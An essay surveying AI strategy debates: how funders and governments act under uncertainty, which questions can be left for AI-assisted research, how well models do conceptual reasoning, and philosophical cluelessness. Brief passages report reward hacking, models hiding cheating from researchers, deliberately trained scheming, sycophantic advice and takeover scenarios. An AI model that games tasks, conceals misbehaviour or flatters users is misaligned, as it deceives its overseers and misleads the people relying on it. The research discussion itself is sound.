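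By then Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with others who had long worked in the field. They disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer and about the most likely routes to catastrophe, and he thought they might agree even less than they had a few years before. He noted that this may be partly because the field now had more experienced people, and so more views. Some of these experts may be right, but a funder who can't tell which ones is in much the same position as a funder with no expert to consult.

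So the money went mostly to research, to scholarships and career advice, to training for people who might later have influence, and to the few goals that already looked sound. Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that its giving across all causes rose by over 50% that year. Its open call for AI governance proposals, a copy of which is on Longterm Wiki, closed in January 2026. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, its new head of public policy, Watney, expects to run short of people with the judgement to make grants and build organisations before he runs short of money. Muehlhauser had also complained of too few people. Watney is less troubled than Muehlhauser by the lack of agreed goals, because he wants to fund institutions that could serve many goals.

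### What it means to be ready

In 2021 Karnofsky ended his series on the "most important century" with a "call to vigilance" in place of the usual call to action. He described his mood as a mix of intensity, urgency, confusion and hesitance, and warned readers against rushing to do something and then moving on. He suggested that they learn about AI, science and national security, move their careers closer to these subjects and meet others who cared about them. He also asked them to fill in a form about their skills and interests, because he often had to look for a particular kind of person and didn't know who was out there. In 2024 he pointed readers to a census that 80,000 Hours was compiling for much the same purpose.

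In 2022 Karnofsky argued, in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, that a shortage of good research was holding back the cause he ranked highest. He estimated that fewer than 20 people across all organisations worked full-time on the questions he had in mind. One of them was how hard it will be to make advanced AI do what its designers intend. If there were good arguments that this will be very hard, funders could spend heavily on spreading them and on getting developers to cooperate, whereas good arguments that it won't be could lead them to help the wisest countries and companies get ahead. A funder who guesses wrong pays for roughly the opposite of what the world needs. Karnofsky still wanted people to build up money, connections and political influence in the meantime, hoping they would later know how to use them.

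Skills keep their value best when they could serve opposite goals. Someone who knows how Congress writes a law can help to tighten the rules on AI or to loosen them. Muehlhauser narrowed the choice by guessing who would make the important decisions, and when. He thought that if this century has a "crunch time" for AI, it will most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. He expected many of the decisions in that period to be made by technology and security officials in the United States, China and a few other places, by AI companies with vast computing resources, and perhaps by a few chip makers. He advised people to earn credibility over many years of service so that they could help during the crunch time.

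In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, Karnofsky points out that people who excel at work with no obvious connection to a good cause get to know others who excel, and may later persuade them to do a lot of good.

Open Philanthropy was willing to save money, the most flexible resource, for better opportunities, but savings become useless if the decisive period passes before they are spent. Suppose a fund grows by 5% a year for ten years, to 1.63 times its original size, and that each year there is a 10% chance that the last good moment to spend it passes. The chance that the fund is still useful after ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so a dollar saved is worth about 57 cents spent today. With these invented numbers, saving makes sense only if the later opportunities are at least 1.76 times as good as the present ones.

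### Governments that can act later

Winter and Bullock apply the same idea to governments. Their approach, "radical optionality", is for a government to avoid heavy regulation for now and build the capacity to regulate well if the need becomes clear. They assume that transformative AI could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, and that governments will have to oversee it because of its military importance. They also assume that this capacity takes years to build, because a government has to recruit scarce experts, set up secure channels for information and write flexible laws.

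Most of their measures would gather information. Companies would report on their most advanced models, employees could disclose dangers without fear of dismissal, and government bodies would test models themselves. An agency, which can act faster than a legislature, would decide which models count as advanced. The burden on companies could be light. Winter and Bullock say a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

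Another reason to have proposals ready, Watney argues, is that governments often do nothing about a subject for years and then make sweeping changes all at once. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the United States created NASA, the military research agency DARPA and a national education programme within a year. A major cyberattack, or compelling evidence of misaligned behaviour in systems that a company uses internally, might prompt similarly rapid action on AI. If nobody has prepared tested ideas and draft bills by then, legislators may adopt rules that the industry wrote or whatever other proposals are available. Watney also sees essentially no downside to properly funding the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing body, at about $84 million a year.

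Winter and Bullock go further and argue that governments should spend an almost unlimited amount on such preparation. Even if a measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing, they reason, a 5% chance of a better transition is worth the cost. They warn governments about counterproductive measures, but give that risk too little weight in this calculation, since a 5% chance of equal harm would cancel the gain.

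Like regulation and the Off Switch, such capacity could help a government that meant to abuse it. Winter and Bullock propose limiting what the agency may do and having Congress and the White House oversee it, but this would offer little protection if the danger came from the White House.

### If clarity never comes, or comes too late

Muehlhauser himself gave evidence that the research might not succeed. Several people, including him, had spent years trying to gain strategic clarity, and in 2021 he wasn't sure that they had much more of it. One answer is that people also gain clarity by watching events, since some scenarios become less likely as time passes. Another is that researchers can make progress on narrower questions. Muehlhauser later pointed to Saif Khan, who wrote a series of papers on the supply chain for advanced chips. After five papers, Muehlhauser couldn't tell whether they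 were making strategic progress. By about the eighth, two years in, he saw a thorough, though still uncertain, case for a particular set of policies. But nobody can yet look up whether slower AI progress would be safer, the way a patient researcher can look up who makes which chips and with what machines.

Even a successful researcher may finish too late. When Flynn made his case in 2017, a reader with inside knowledge of Washington warned that AI would not stay neglected for long. If strategists held back, governments would still make policy, but with less thought, and people who got involved early would gain influence that latecomers might never get. Winter and Bullock similarly argue that a government that starts to prepare only when the risks are unmistakable will probably have missed its chance to make a measured response.

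They and Watney answer that people can prepare now and choose later. This helps, but somebody still has to decide which bills to draft, and the preparation may take longer than the time left. Watney reports that researchers at AI companies see a realistic chance that AI systems will begin a cycle of improving themselves within 12 to 24 months, which is less time than a student following Flynn's advice would need to finish a three-year law degree.

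Another objection is to the method. AI strategy depends on governments, companies and universities, and one of Flynn's critics compared these to the medical establishment, which the critic knew from experience. The critic thought ten bright outsiders writing hypotheses about medicine would produce nonsense that someone with years in the field could refute in minutes. The critic therefore wanted people to learn about institutions by dealing with them or working in them, even on less important issues.

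Muehlhauser largely accepted this. He advised most would-be strategy researchers to work first in a relevant part of government or a leading AI company, ideally both. Flynn had also asked for people with high-level experience of policy, defence and diplomacy. People learn from such experience what an agency is able and willing to do, but they may still not know whether doing it would make the world safer, so they also need the research.

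### Acting in order to learn

Another of Flynn's readers proposed starting with some measures and correcting them as results come in. Nobody can anticipate every way a policy may go wrong, so people who wait for a complete picture may never act.

Suppose a policy has an even chance of producing a gain or a loss of one unit a year for ten years. If nobody can repeal it, its expected value is zero. If people notice a bad policy and repeal it after two years, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = +4 units. The policy is then worth trying even for someone who has no idea whether it will help. This depends on the results showing quickly and people being able to change course.

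Company safety policies have tested this view in practice. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, Karnofsky looks back on the "responsible scaling policies" that he and METR worked on, in which a company sets out the safeguards it will put in place as its models become more dangerous. He encouraged companies to publish a first version, with a clear process for changing it, and to improve it as they learned. He now works at Anthropic, one of these companies, and has a large financial stake in it because his wife is its president and a co-founder.

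Some of this worked. Anthropic's security team said it needed more staff to meet the new policy, and got them. The company also prioritized software that stops users from tricking its models into helping with chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky says most of the regulation that has passed or looks likely to pass borrows heavily from these policies.

But companies also made commitments that he now thinks unreasonable. Some promised, or seemed to promise, to pause while competitors carried on. Changing such commitments was far more painful than he and METR had expected, because some outsiders saw a revision as a betrayal. Critics of Anthropic could add that companies are most likely to call a promise unreasonable when keeping it is about to become expensive.

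A study probably could not have established in advance which commitments a fast-moving company can keep, which supports the advocates of acting. Yet even voluntary policies that companies meant to revise proved hard to change, and laws are harder to change. The companies also learned mainly about their own behaviour, rather than whether it makes a good outcome more likely, and Muehlhauser found little agreement on the latter.

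### What changed once there were systems to study

In the mid-2010s no AI system was capable enough to teach safety researchers much about the dangers they feared. Karnofsky recalls that people could theorise, raise awareness or build a community, but had little way of telling whether any of it worked. He calls the advice on what to do the "lamest part" of his 2021 series. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours he had a four-part plan: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful and careful AI company, and information security. By 2025 he could list 39 projects he wanted people to take on.

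One of them concerns "reward hacking", in which a model does whatever makes it look as if it has completed a task. For example, a model asked to write an app may build the expected answers into the code so that the app only appears to work. If training rewards this, the model may learn to behave in ways that nobody intended. Researchers have tried telling the model that such shortcuts are fine during training, and that they are not fine when it does real work. Karnofsky says this apparently helps somewhat. Researchers also train models to scheme on purpose, to test ways of detecting or correcting it.

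This removes much of the case for telling talented people to wait. An engineer, a lawyer or a security specialist can contribute without the rare skill Flynn described of disentangling vague questions. Defining projects for outsiders, which Muehlhauser found difficult, has also become easier, at least in technical work, because a researcher can reduce reward hacking without ever thinking about the distant future.

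The argument about policy has weakened much less. Karnofsky sees no way to reach low risk unless governments play an important part. Yet in 2025 he suspected that slightly too many people were going into federal policy, because the political climate was poor and he wasn't sure that work done then would be useful if the climate changed. Experiments on models also can't by themselves show whether faster AI progress is safer or which country should lead.

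Experiments can mislead, too. A model that stops cheating where researchers can see it may have learned to hide the cheating, although Karnofsky thinks today's models are still weak enough for researchers to put some limits on this. Technical advice has also reversed. Watney recalls that two or three years earlier, most people in AI safety wanted developers to include alignment research in training data so that models would understand what people wanted of them. The emerging view is that developers should leave it out, because it can also teach models to evade the safeguards it describes. Any developer that followed the earlier advice has already trained models on it.

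## The view that most strategic questions can wait

AI systems may soon be able to help people research the strategic questions that experiments on those systems can't settle. In *Which questions can't we punt?* (February 2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt, Rose Hadshar and Lizka Vaintrob of Forethought say they expect AI to multiply humanity's capacity for strategy research. They therefore think researchers should now study mainly what people have to decide before then, and "punt" most other questions, or leave them for later.

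### Why waiting makes sense

AI strategy has more open questions than researchers have time to answer. If research capacity later reaches 100 times today's level, a year of the whole field's work now on a question that could have waited would save later researchers less than four days. But a year of research on a decision that governments will make in 2028 might change that decision.

The essay's "early period" ends a month or two after the capacity for strategy research reaches 100 times today's, which gives the new capacity time to produce something. Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and Vaintrob guess that the period will last about five years, but it could last anywhere from 1.5 to 15. People can put off a question they must settle in 2034 if the period ends in 2031, but not if it lasts until 2041. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to pin down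 when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty should affect how people divide the work between them.

How much happens during the early period depends on the order in which AI gains abilities. If AI becomes good at strategy before it changes much else, people can leave most of the hard questions for later. But if it first transforms armies, laboratories and labour markets, people will have to get through those changes with roughly the understanding they have now. The essay also assumes some continuity, so that small transformations usually come before large ones of the same kind. If AI progress jumped suddenly, superintelligence could arrive before the extra research capacity had helped.

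The three authors want more people to ask what human beings need to understand soon. This view differs from the claim that enough is known to act, because its supporters don't think the strategy for the next few years is settled. It also differs from starting with whatever will matter most in the end. The authors think both of those approaches have their place, as does following one's curiosity.

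### What people need to know soon

The essay sorts the timely questions into five clusters:

- Some concern the early period itself, such as which abilities AI will gain first, whether a few companies will dominate the industry, and which human institutions will still matter.
- Others concern early dangers. Could an AI system seek power before it is superintelligent? Could someone stage a coup with AI not much better than today's? Which checks and balances will stop working once AI does much of the work of government?
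- A third cluster looks a little further ahead and asks what position people should want to be in when the early period ends, and which earlier actions will be hard to reverse.
- The fourth asks what people can change, for example by speeding up some uses of AI and slowing down others. Tools that help people cooperate could also help criminals collude, so someone has to work out which ones to build.
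- The last cluster is about basic concepts. People don't have good ways of thinking about what sort of thing an AI system is, or about a system made up of many others. They also don't know whether the familiar dangers of AI takeover, misuse and coups cover the most important cases.

The essay suggests limiting even questions about later periods to roughly the time before the world economy has grown a hundredfold. That would take about 155 years at 3% annual growth, but less than seven if AI made the economy double every year. Most of the future lies beyond that point, but the authors doubt that anyone can reason reliably backwards from there through several eras in which people will have options that nobody can list today.

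There is an argument for starting now on the questions about concepts, even though they look the least urgent. AI may learn to answer questions within existing concepts before it can devise better ones, so good concepts would make its later research more useful. One reader was sceptical because such work is slow and its results are hard to judge. That is a fair worry about paying people to do it, but it is also a reason to expect AI to take over this work late, since developers have trouble training a model on work they can't judge.

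### What can wait

The essay argues that researchers should assume a question about a later stage can wait unless they have a specific reason to study it now. Asking when an issue will arise is nearly always worthwhile, because the answer determines whether anything else about it is urgent. The essay also recommends a quick first look at many of the questions it postpones, in case some of them can't wait.

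| Topic | Leave for later | Study now |
|---|---|---|
| AI welfare | How companies should respond to different kinds of self-report from AI systems, and which ways of running a system improve its welfare | When AI systems might deserve moral concern, which early decisions would be hard to undo, and what the public will come to believe |
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker AI systems, and which functions of the law people will still need |
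| Alignment of superintelligence | Plans that assume superintelligence arrives in a world much like today's | Misalignment in earlier systems, and how to build systems that people can trust with later problems |
| Coups | Defences against coups that only much stronger AI makes possible | Coups that could happen sooner, and coalitions that would resist later ones |
| Space | How to divide the galaxies and enforce the division | Basic concepts, and a rough idea of what might happen |
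| Deals with AI systems | Exactly which goals would lead a misaligned AI to accept a deal | Whether systems capable of making deals will appear before people want to make them |

The last two rows don't fit well with Forethought's list of projects, which includes a space governance institute and a broker for deals with misaligned AI. A reader of the essay agreed that its AI welfare examples could wait but thought other work on AI welfare was worth doing now. People may soon form opinions about AI welfare for bad reasons, and good norms may be easy to establish before they do. This is consistent with the essay's question of which early decisions will be hard to undo.

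Alignment is the riskiest topic to postpone. The AI that could do the later research would come from the same process that produces superintelligence, so it might arrive only a few months earlier. People would then have to finish the postponed work in those months, using systems whose own alignment was in doubt. The essay does not propose postponing work on earlier systems, and it grants that research directly on superintelligence is reasonable on some views of the future.

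### How much less today's work is worth

In an online reply to the essay, Ord agreed that the argument works if people are certain that AI will do more than 100 times as much work on a topic before anyone needs the answer. But they aren't certain, and he showed how much difference that makes.

Suppose that later AI work will make today's research on a topic redundant with probability *p*, and that otherwise no appreciable extra work will happen. Today's research then keeps about (1 − *p*) of the value it would have had with no prospect of AI help. At 50% it keeps half, and at 90% it keeps a tenth. (It keeps slightly more than this, because research that AI later repeats a hundredfold may still be worth up to 1% of its original value.)

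A late topic that is *m* times as valuable before the discount as an urgent one that AI will not take over in time is still the better choice when *m*(1 − *p*) is greater than 1. At *m* = 3 the break-even is *p* = 2/3, so a researcher who could do three times as much good on AI welfare as on any urgent question should choose AI welfare unless the chance that AI will take over the work is more than two in three. Ord thinks differences of this size aren't rare, because the value of a given person's work varies so much between topics. He concludes that timing should be an important factor in choosing what to study, but shouldn't rule topics out.

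He also considered how a whole field should divide its effort. He assumed logarithmic returns, so each doubling of the total work on a topic adds the same amount of value. If *w* is the importance of a topic and *x* is the work already done on it, one more hour is worth *w*/*x*, or *w*(1 − *p*)/*x* after the discount. The field does the most good when one more hour is worth the same on every topic, which happens when *x* is proportional to *w*(1 − *p*).

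If two topics are equally important, but one is urgent and AI has a 90% chance of taking over work on the other, the second should get a tenth as much work as the first, or about 9% of the total. If the second were three times as important as the first, it should get about 23%, which is more than a brief first look would take. But these shares include past work, so if the less urgent topic has already had more than its share, it should get no new work until the urgent one catches up.

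Ord noted that his all-or-nothing assumption might affect the result, but under logarithmic returns the effect is small. If AI later does four times as much work on a topic as people have done, one more hour of work today keeps a fifth of its value. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI does a hundred times as much work as people have, a 30% chance that it does four times as much, and a 20% chance that it doesn't help. Today's work then keeps about 27% of its value, and three quarters of that comes from the case where AI doesn't help.

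### Planning for a future without AI help

Cotton-Barratt accepted the mathematics but had two doubts about how Ord used it. One was about treating the uncertainty as a simple discount. If today's research on a late topic matters mainly in a future where AI help fails to arrive, he thought researchers should consider that future separately and ask what would be useful in it. He expects it to be considerably worse than a future with timely help, but research done now could achieve either more or less there.

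The answer could greatly change the result. At *p* = 0.9, today's work keeps a tenth of its value if it is as useful without AI help as people first estimated. If it is four times as useful, because nobody else has prepared anything, it keeps 40%. If events are so chaotic that nobody reads it, it keeps almost nothing. Ord agreed that this is the correct method. He found it easy enough to apply once a project is under way, because a researcher can write for readers who will have no advanced AI to consult. It is harder for someone still choosing between topics.

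People can also make timely AI help more likely. Suppose a good answer to some late question is worth 100 units, and AI has an 80% chance of supplying it in time. A project that gives people a 10% chance of finding the answer themselves is worth 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2 units. A project that raises the chance of timely AI help from 80% to 83% is worth 3 units, and it has a similar benefit for every other important question that AI would answer. Cotton-Barratt and Ord both thought this kind of work could be important. One reader of the essay asked whether Forethought should do strategy research at all, instead of concentrating on handing it over to AI successfully.

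Cotton-Barratt also doubted Ord's claim that *p* can hardly ever exceed 90%. A singularity would bring enormous progress in many areas, and some things people will eventually want to do are far harder than others. By the time they can do the hardest ones, the research will have been easy for a long time. People before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that humanity would have much more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon. He also thinks tools for strategic thinking are such an obvious idea that somebody will probably build them before the most radical changes.

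The Moon comparison works well for dividing up galaxies, because settling them requires a vast industrial base that would take time to build even with AI. It works less well for alignment, where there may be little time. Ord still thought that only a few topics could be put off with more than 90% confidence. People outside the AI companies may not have access to the best tools, and they may need the analysis earlier than expected because new ideas take time to spread. AI may also become excellent at engineering well before it becomes good at philosophy.

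Later AI work will make today's research redundant only if AI is good at that kind of research, the people who need it have access, the results arrive in time, and the results are correct. If each condition has a 90% chance and they are independent, all four hold only 66% of the time, just below the break-even for a topic three times as valuable as the alternative. The true figure may be higher because the conditions probably aren't independent. A world with plenty of AI research would tend to meet several of them together. Even so, someone who feels 90% sure that a question can wait should check whether they have considered all four.

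### Preparation that takes time

Strategy research is almost entirely thinking, which is why AI could speed it up so much. One reader pointed out that other preparation, such as monitoring and defences against biological threats, has built-in delays. An AI system might take only an afternoon to design a network for detecting new pathogens, but people would still have to manufacture the equipment, install it and train staff.

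The deadline for answering a question is the date by which the resulting measures must be in place, minus the time it takes to implement them. If a country needs a detection network in five years and building it takes three, officials must choose a design within two. A question about events well after the early period may therefore need an answer during that period.

Coalitions also take time to build, and the essay lists them among the things to start early. According to the essay, some people probably won't defer quickly to AI advice on strategy, so what people already believe may still matter once better advice is available. Limited access can cause further delay, since even a large budget for running AI models doesn't help if a company keeps its best model to itself or uses all its computing power for other work.

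### How well AI systems do this research so far

How long the early period lasts depends on how soon AI becomes good at research whose answers nobody can easily check. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), who work at Redwood Research and Anthropic, describe the most direct test in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. They call reasoning "conceptual" when evidence is limited, nobody can verify the answer in practice, and people have to rely heavily on argument. The index combines three tests:

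- The largest, which makes up 60% of the index, has 1,461 arguments against 560 short position texts. Experts rated how good each argument is, and a model has to do the same. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the score is the correlation between the model's ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100. The experts don't fully agree with one another, so the best achievable score is about 85.
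- A consistency test makes up 20%. For example, a model should never give a lower probability to one claim than to that claim and another one together.
- The last 20% comes from 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which someone can predict the model's behaviour, or in which it deals with copies of itself. The best model answered 98% correctly, while random guessing gets 40%, according to Epoch AI.

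In August 2026 the top model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the whole index, which has an estimated ceiling of about 91. Scores had risen at a roughly constant rate since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to approach the ceiling on the argument test in about a year, around August 2027. That is also the earliest date in the essay's range for the end of the early period.

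This is good evidence that models are improving at judging arguments. It is weaker evidence that they will soon do strategy research, because the index doesn't yet measure whether a model can produce good arguments, let alone choose a worthwhile question or invent a useful concept. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the arguments, so a model that shared her blind spots would score higher than it should. Anthropic, whose model scored highest, also helped build the index.

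*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), an earlier description of the argument test, gives an example of a model misjudging an argument. One text claims to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. It argues that Bertie ought to marry Madeline because Aunt Dahlia believes he ought to, and all her beliefs are true. A critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection fails because that premise only reports what she believes. The moral claim comes in with the second premise, which implies that she is right about what people ought to do. Three experts rated the objection's strength between 0 and 0.1, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it a well-known point. The researchers found it fairly typical at the time for the model to reach a wrong conclusion like this without much thought. Newer models are better, but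 a busy reader could easily miss a confident mistake of this kind.

Evidence from work inside AI companies suggests a similar weakness. METR's *June 2026 progress report* describes AI agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress is easy to check. The agents did significantly worse when a task required strategic judgement or an understanding of opponents. More computing power may not close this gap quickly. James Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Forethought, 2026) explains that some models now keep improving when they use far more computation on a task than they ever did in training. He expects this to go further in fields where small steps forward are easy to recognise, such as mathematics.

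Results from business strategy are mixed. AI beat human forecasters in a tournament on the prospects of technology ventures (University of Michigan, *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*). Felipe Csaszar, one of the researchers, cautioned that the setting was narrow and that strategic foresight has no recognised champions for AI to beat. Such tests are also hard to run. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) points out that the outcomes of most real events are already available to researchers and models, so a model that appears to predict an outcome may be recalling it.

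In a business simulation run by researchers, language models from late 2024 and early 2025 scored above the average of past MBA students. Leading models from later in 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored below it, partly because they favoured the existing business and invested too little in future growth. Those models are no longer the best available, but the reversal shows that a generally better model can be worse at a particular kind of strategy. In a survey of the field, Csaszar, Lee and colleagues (2026) predict that AI will enter business strategy where people can best measure its performance, rather than where the work requires the deepest reasoning.

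Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about decision theory, thinks AI is even more skewed than people towards short, checkable tasks, and worse than people at philosophy. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research may be an intermediate training checkpoint* suggests a possible cause, which is that training on problems with checkable answers may damage open-ended thinking. If so, an earlier version of a model would be better at philosophy. Its author knew of no test of this idea. The steady rise in the Conceptual Reasoning Index is evidence against severe damage, though an earlier version of a model might still have scored higher than the final one.

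If engineering does come first, *p* should differ between topics. People can be fairly confident that AI will soon help with chip supply chains or the design of monitoring equipment, where they can check much of the work. They should be less confident about AI welfare and the basic concepts of alignment, which depend on philosophical judgement. The essay recommends doing conceptual work on both of these topics now, which this evidence supports.

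### Advice that is persuasive and wrong

People can usually check whether a gap that an AI system finds in a plan is real, but they have no comparable way to check its claim that the plan has no gaps. Cooper and colleagues warn that companies may make a model's judgement worse by training it too hard to please its users. A model with that tendency would be most reassuring to the people who most needed correcting. *Which questions can't we punt?* treats this as an early problem that people should work on now, so that AI research doesn't overwhelm them with convincing but worthless work.

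An official who follows bad advice may do worse than one who gets none. If good advice gains 10 units and bad advice loses 30, an official who can't tell them apart benefits on average only if more than 75% of the advice is good. Speed could make the problem worse. *AI as Strategist* (2026) describes experiments in which even models that recognised the risk of escalation could get into exchanges that led towards conflict. If people hand strategic questions to such systems, the systems may end up making the decisions as well, too quickly for anyone to intervene.

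This gives people a reason to research some questions that could wait, even if AI will later do far more of the work. One reader of the essay compared this to hiring, which is easier for someone who knows how to do the job. People who have carefully worked through a few questions about AI welfare or superintelligence can use them to rule out AI systems that aren't ready to advise on the rest. They can check whether a system finds the considerations they found and notices the mistakes they have since corrected.

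## The view that nobody can rank actions by their total consequences

It makes sense to act now, study the question first or leave it to better tools only if somebody can eventually tell which action does more good. Some philosophers doubt that anybody can, at least when counting the effects on everyone an action ever affects. They call this cluelessness, which means being unable to say whether an action's total consequences are better than, worse than or equal to those of an alternative. It is easiest to see in ordinary kindness and charity.

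### Why ordinary uncertainty is harmless

Someone who helps an old woman across the road changes the timing of her day and his own, and then of everyone they delay. Hilary Greaves (2016) points out in *Cluelessness* that some of those people will conceive a child that day, and that a delay of a few seconds almost certainly changes which child is conceived. That child will do things another child would not have done, and so will its descendants. These effects don't fade with time, and in the end they matter far more than the help did.

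These later effects don't cancel out either. Suppose an action has 10,000 of them, each independent and equally likely to be one unit good or one unit bad. The total will be small compared with 10,000 but rarely near zero. Its average size is about 80 units, and with a million effects it is about 800. Knowing that an action does one unit of good therefore gives people almost no evidence about which choice will turn out better, and Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident about that.

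People can choose well even if they can't rank actions by their total consequences, because they can choose by expected value. For every way that helping a woman could lead to the birth of a dictator, there is an equally plausible way that walking past her could. Anyone who gives the two equal probability can ignore both and count only the benefit of helping her. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) repeats a priest's story that his predecessor had, as a boy, saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning. If the story is true, the rescue had terrible consequences, but the rescuer had no reason to expect them and was right to help.

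Greaves calls this "simple" cluelessness. Her solution uses the principle of indifference, under which people should give two possibilities equal probability when they have no more reason to believe one than the other. Careless use of the principle leads to contradictions. If you know nothing about a book's colour, you could give red a probability of one half by dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red", or one tenth by listing ten colours. The philosopher James Lenman rejects this kind of reasoning altogether. Greaves answers that the contradictions show only that the principle needs limits, and that medical statistics depends on some version of it. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and harder cases fails, which would make cluelessness a worse problem than she thinks. Her answer is convincing at least where the two stories mirror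 each other exactly.

### When there are reasons on both sides

Often, people have specific reasons to think that one action's further effects will tend to be better than another's, other specific reasons to think they will tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh them against each other. Greaves calls this "complex" cluelessness.

Her example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. Evaluators count the children's deaths that the nets prevent but leave out the effects on population, which could be larger. More children survive, but parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer. People also disagree about whether a larger population would be good, since it puts more strain on the natural world but may produce more inventions. The arguments that the world has too many people and that it has too few are not symmetrical, so a donor can't assume they cancel out.

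Mogensen thinks that a donor, unlike a roulette player, doesn't know the odds of each outcome, because the evidence doesn't support any single set of odds. He represents her beliefs by imprecise probabilities, meaning a set of probability distributions instead of one. For example, her set might include every probability from 10% to 60% that the nets' effects on population do harm.

He then compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which on 2018 estimates could save a young child's life for about $4,500, with Make-A-Wish, which grants wishes to seriously ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. Bednets may also affect economic growth, technology and the environment, and through them, very slightly, the risk of human extinction. Mogensen cites an estimate by Bostrom that lowering this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, which implies at least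 10¹⁶ future lives. A donation that saves one child would therefore do more harm than good if it raised the risk of extinction by more than one part in 10¹⁶, and nobody has evidence precise enough to rule that out. Some probability distributions in the donor's set will favour the nets and others the wishes, so under the decision rule that Mogensen considers, an impartial donor need not prefer the nets.

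Mogensen has similar doubts about work on AI risk. This work targets the long-run future, which dominates the calculation, but nobody can observe whether it succeeds. He admits he can't prove that a reasonable person's probabilities must be so spread out, and he relies largely on intuition. He is even inclined to believe the usual rankings of effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. But he doesn't know of a decision theory that would support those rankings while taking the uncertainty seriously.

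### The unawareness argument

Mogensen's donor can at least name the effects she is worried about. Someone who wants to influence transformative AI also faces unawareness, which means not having thought of some possible outcomes, or understanding them only vaguely.

"Misaligned AI takes over" is one such outline. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, notes that it covers both a future in which AI turns everything within reach into paperclips and one in which it leaves humans 1% of the reachable universe. Suppose these are the only possibilities, and are worth 0 and 1 respectively. Someone who gives the second a weight of 0.2 values a takeover at 0.2, while someone who gives it 0.8 values a takeover at 0.8. If the alternative to takeover is worth 0.5, they disagree about which is better, and neither has evidence for the exact weight.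 There is also a "catch-all", which contains every future nobody has thought of.

In 2026 DiGiovanni restated his argument as three premises:

- The normative premise concerns what would justify preferring action A to action B on impartial grounds, which give equal weight to everyone affected, anywhere and at any time. It isn't enough that A follows a good rule of thumb. People need some reason to expect that, if they could add up every possible consequence, they would find that A has the higher expected value.
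- According to the conceptual premise, people whose understanding of the consequences is too coarse have no such reason. They can't say that A's expected value would be higher, lower or equal, and they shouldn't force a "best guess".
- The empirical premise is that people's understanding really is that coarse, for any pair of actions.

It follows that nobody is justified, on impartial grounds, in preferring any action to any other.

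This doesn't mean that all actions are equally good. If two jobs had exactly equal expected value, adding a small bonus to one would make it better. But suppose one job's advantage over the other could reasonably be estimated at anywhere from −50 to +50 units. A bonus of one unit shifts the range to −49 to +51, and we still can't tell which job is better. So a little evidence in favour of one action isn't enough to rank it above another.

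This view doesn't mean that nothing matters. A researcher who refuses to hide a dangerous test result because hiding it would be dishonest still has that reason, since it never depended on total consequences. The view also gives nobody a reason to stop working on AI safety, because people can't rank the total consequences of doing nothing either.

Some critics object that people always have to choose, so every pair of options must be comparable. DiGiovanni answers that having to choose gives no impartial reason for either option. He is more comfortable rejecting exact expected values than rejecting best guesses, and says he is relatively confused about both best guesses and the normative premise. What someone who rejects the argument should work on depends on which part they reject. Nearer-term problems are arguably the right choice for someone who thinks we can legitimately set aside the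 effects nobody can assess. Someone who trusts best guesses about everything has to include even the strangest considerations, and may not favour the projects that are popular now.

The argument also makes it less useful to find a robustly good action. DiGiovanni counts one action as better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. For example, with two distributions, doing nothing might score 0 under both, a safe project +1 under both, and a gamble +10 under one and −10 under the other. The safe project is then better than doing nothing, but neither better nor worse than the gamble. So by this rule, someone who would otherwise take the gamble when transformative AI arrives has no impartial reason to spend years looking for the safe project first, as advocates of more research want her to.

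### A safety programme in numbers

To show what this means for AI, DiGiovanni models a research programme intended to stop misaligned AI from taking over. He assumes that the future will settle into one of four lasting outcomes, and that the programme matters only through its effect on their probabilities. In "Rogue", AI systems that have disempowered humanity make their values permanent and settle space. In "Benevolent", relatively kind people do this, and in "Malevolent", relatively cruel people do. "Other" covers everything else, including a catastrophe that prevents anyone on Earth from settling space.

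| Outcome | Change in its probability | Its value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue | −0.02 to +0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent | −0.005 to +0.01 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent | Whatever makes the four changes add up to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Other | −0.021 to +0.026 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

DiGiovanni calls these numbers wild guesses, and he wants to show that nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. The programme could reduce the chance of a takeover by up to two percentage points, but it could also raise that chance by one point, for example by making companies complacent, speeding up AI capabilities or drawing researchers away from better projects. How good each outcome would be is just as uncertain. People may cooperate less than AI systems, or think less carefully before making their values permanent. If nobody from Earth settles space, alien civilisations might, and nobody knows whether they would do better.

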